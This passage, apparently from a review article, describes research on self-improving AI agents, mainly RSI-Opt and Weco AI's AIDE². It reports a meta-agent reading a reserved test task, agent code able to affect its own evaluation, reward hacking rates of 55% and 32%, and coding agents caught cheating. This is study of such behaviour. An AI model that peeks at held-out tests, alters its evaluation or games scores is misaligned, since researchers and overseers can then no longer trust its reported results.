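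A language-model agent normally keeps nothing from one run to the next. RSI-Opt gives it a *policy* that carries over: a prompt, a playbook of written advice, a library of tested code, and a schedule of when to intervene. Between runs, a separate meta-agent reviews what happened and rewrites the policy. RSI-Opt keeps every valid version in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Over five generations, the meta-agent produced 20 new policies, all valid.

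Three tasks guided this evolution. Each task's score is the improvement over its standard optimiser and settings, divided by how much the standard result varies between random seeds. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, with scores in brackets. "Fixed prompt" is the same agent without an evolved policy.

| Task | Standard result | Fixed prompt | Evolved policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
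| Image classifier, accuracy | 94.60% | 94.55% (−0.3) | 94.78% (+1.1) |
| Small language model, loss | 4.480 | 4.332 (+18.5) | 4.307 (+21.6) |
| Generator of handwritten digits, loss | 0.1700 | 0.1647 (+13.3) | 0.1619 (+20.3) |
| Average score | 0 | +10.48 | +14.33 |

The average depends almost entirely on the last two tasks, because their standard results hardly vary. An improvement of less than 5% in the digit generator's loss counts for about 18 times as much as the classifier's gain. The agent also achieved most of its gain on the language model without the evolved policy.

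The digit generator improved most after the meta-agent trained a tiny network of the same type on an ordinary processor and found that the Muon optimiser worked better than the standard one on some layers. The meta-agent recorded this as an idea that still needed testing on the real task. When later agents tried it there, the score rose from about 9 to 19. Without a controlled rerun, it is impossible to be sure that this change caused the whole increase.

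### Mixed results on new tasks

Lu and colleagues then tried the policy on three more machine-learning problems and three tasks in which a network solves a physics equation. They also gave the policy, unchanged, to two OpenAI models that had not been used to evolve it.

| Model acting as the agent | Three training tasks, without and with the policy | Six new tasks, without and with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
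| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.48 → 14.33 | 5.22 → 4.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.33 → 14.10 | −0.36 → 3.11 |
| GPT-6.1 | 9.90 → 14.21 | 0.80 → 4.30 |

With the policy, all three models did about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, the policy helped the two models that had been weaker without it. Opus improved on four of the six new tasks, but its average fell slightly. The effects varied a lot between tasks. With GPT-6.1, the error on Burgers' equation, which describes a simple fluid, fell by a factor of almost nine, while the loss on a small recurrent language model got worse. The policy probably makes up for gaps in a model's knowledge, but can hinder a model that already has a good approach.

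Evolution also began to overfit the policy to its three training tasks. The average score on those tasks rose at every checkpoint, but on the new machine-learning tasks, the score with Opus went from 8.71 to 9.75 after one generation, then fell to 7.51 after three and ended at 8.23. The first generation mostly added general advice, such as checking what each block of weights is for, while later ones added more recipes for the three training tasks. Learned optimisers trained on a few tasks have the same weakness, and training on more varied tasks would be the obvious thing to try.

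The agent still had to adapt the stored code to each task. When Lu and colleagues ran the library's optimiser without an agent, it scored −21.80 on the new machine-learning tasks, far worse than the standard settings. On the three familiar tasks, keeping only the agent's first change worked as well as letting it make all 20 decisions, but the later decisions helped on the new machine-learning tasks.

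RSI-Opt is not strictly self-referential. The policy changes how an agent changes an optimiser, but the meta-agent's instructions, the language model's weights and the scoring never change. The experiments also do not show how much it matters that each policy builds on earlier ones. That would require a comparison with 20 policies all written from the same starting point.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could be misleading. One meta-agent read the description of a task reserved for testing before the researchers restricted access to files. They excluded its policy and the one descended from it, but information could still have spread through summaries in the shared archive. The optimisers that agents write also run inside the training process, so the researchers cannot rule out every way of interfering with the evaluation. Their record of the changes is also incomplete, because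 nine of the 20 meta-agents reached their time or call limit before explaining what they had done.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from the company Weco AI, applies the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. The outer loop does hill climbing on the research agent's own code, with changes written by another language-model agent instead of generated by random noise. The system keeps a change only if the new agent's solutions do better on data that the research agent never sees.

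In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Every agent had the same budget, so the gains did not come from spending more. The final evolved agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, including one in weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks did not cover. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

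The original agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final agent alternates between five styles of solution and gives extra chances to those it has tried less. Its rule for doing this is similar to the one the hyperagents invented. It also no longer copies its entire history into every prompt, which makes prompts up to 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

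One new rule that survived selection was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it on held-out runs. Another surviving rewrite repaired a scoring script that aborted a whole evaluation when a single test case failed. The researchers note that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. Still, some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair, which also shows that the agent's code could affect its own evaluation.

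The researchers also checked for *reward hacking*, raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Agents wrote faster low-level code for graphics processors, and the researchers tested whether the speed-up carried over to real training programs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although nothing had selected for this directly. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39%, but with only 38 test cases, its difference from the final agent is about three cases, so only the drop from 55% is of much interest.

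Throughout the eight-day run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so the main result shows a fixed improver producing better research agents. The researchers tested self-improvement separately, in what they call an *ignition test*. They put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent reached its final level in about half as many steps, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much and more runs would have cost too much.

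This is the right experiment for the question because it compares two improvers on the same job, but it is discouragingly expensive. Each step has to run a new research agent several times on every task, and noise enters at both levels. The researchers warn that a single lucky grade can lead to a worse agent being adopted, and all later steps then build on it. They also find the evolved agents hard to interpret and cannot say which parts produce the gains.

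### Other tests of automatically designed agents

AIDE² produced an agent at least as good as one that engineers had built, but other attempts to automate agent design have had mixed results. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for mathematics, science and programming tests. Only 5 of 39 results beat the average for human-built agents, and the organisers caught some of the coding agents cheating. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that automatically designed agents rarely improved performance enough to justify the extra cost of designing and running them.

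Repeated testing can also change whether an evolved agent counts as an improvement. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their starting agents, running every task eight times. Eleven became more reliable, and ten could solve a wider range of tasks. Four improved on one measure but got worse on the other, and three got worse on both, although all 16 had won their evolutionary runs.
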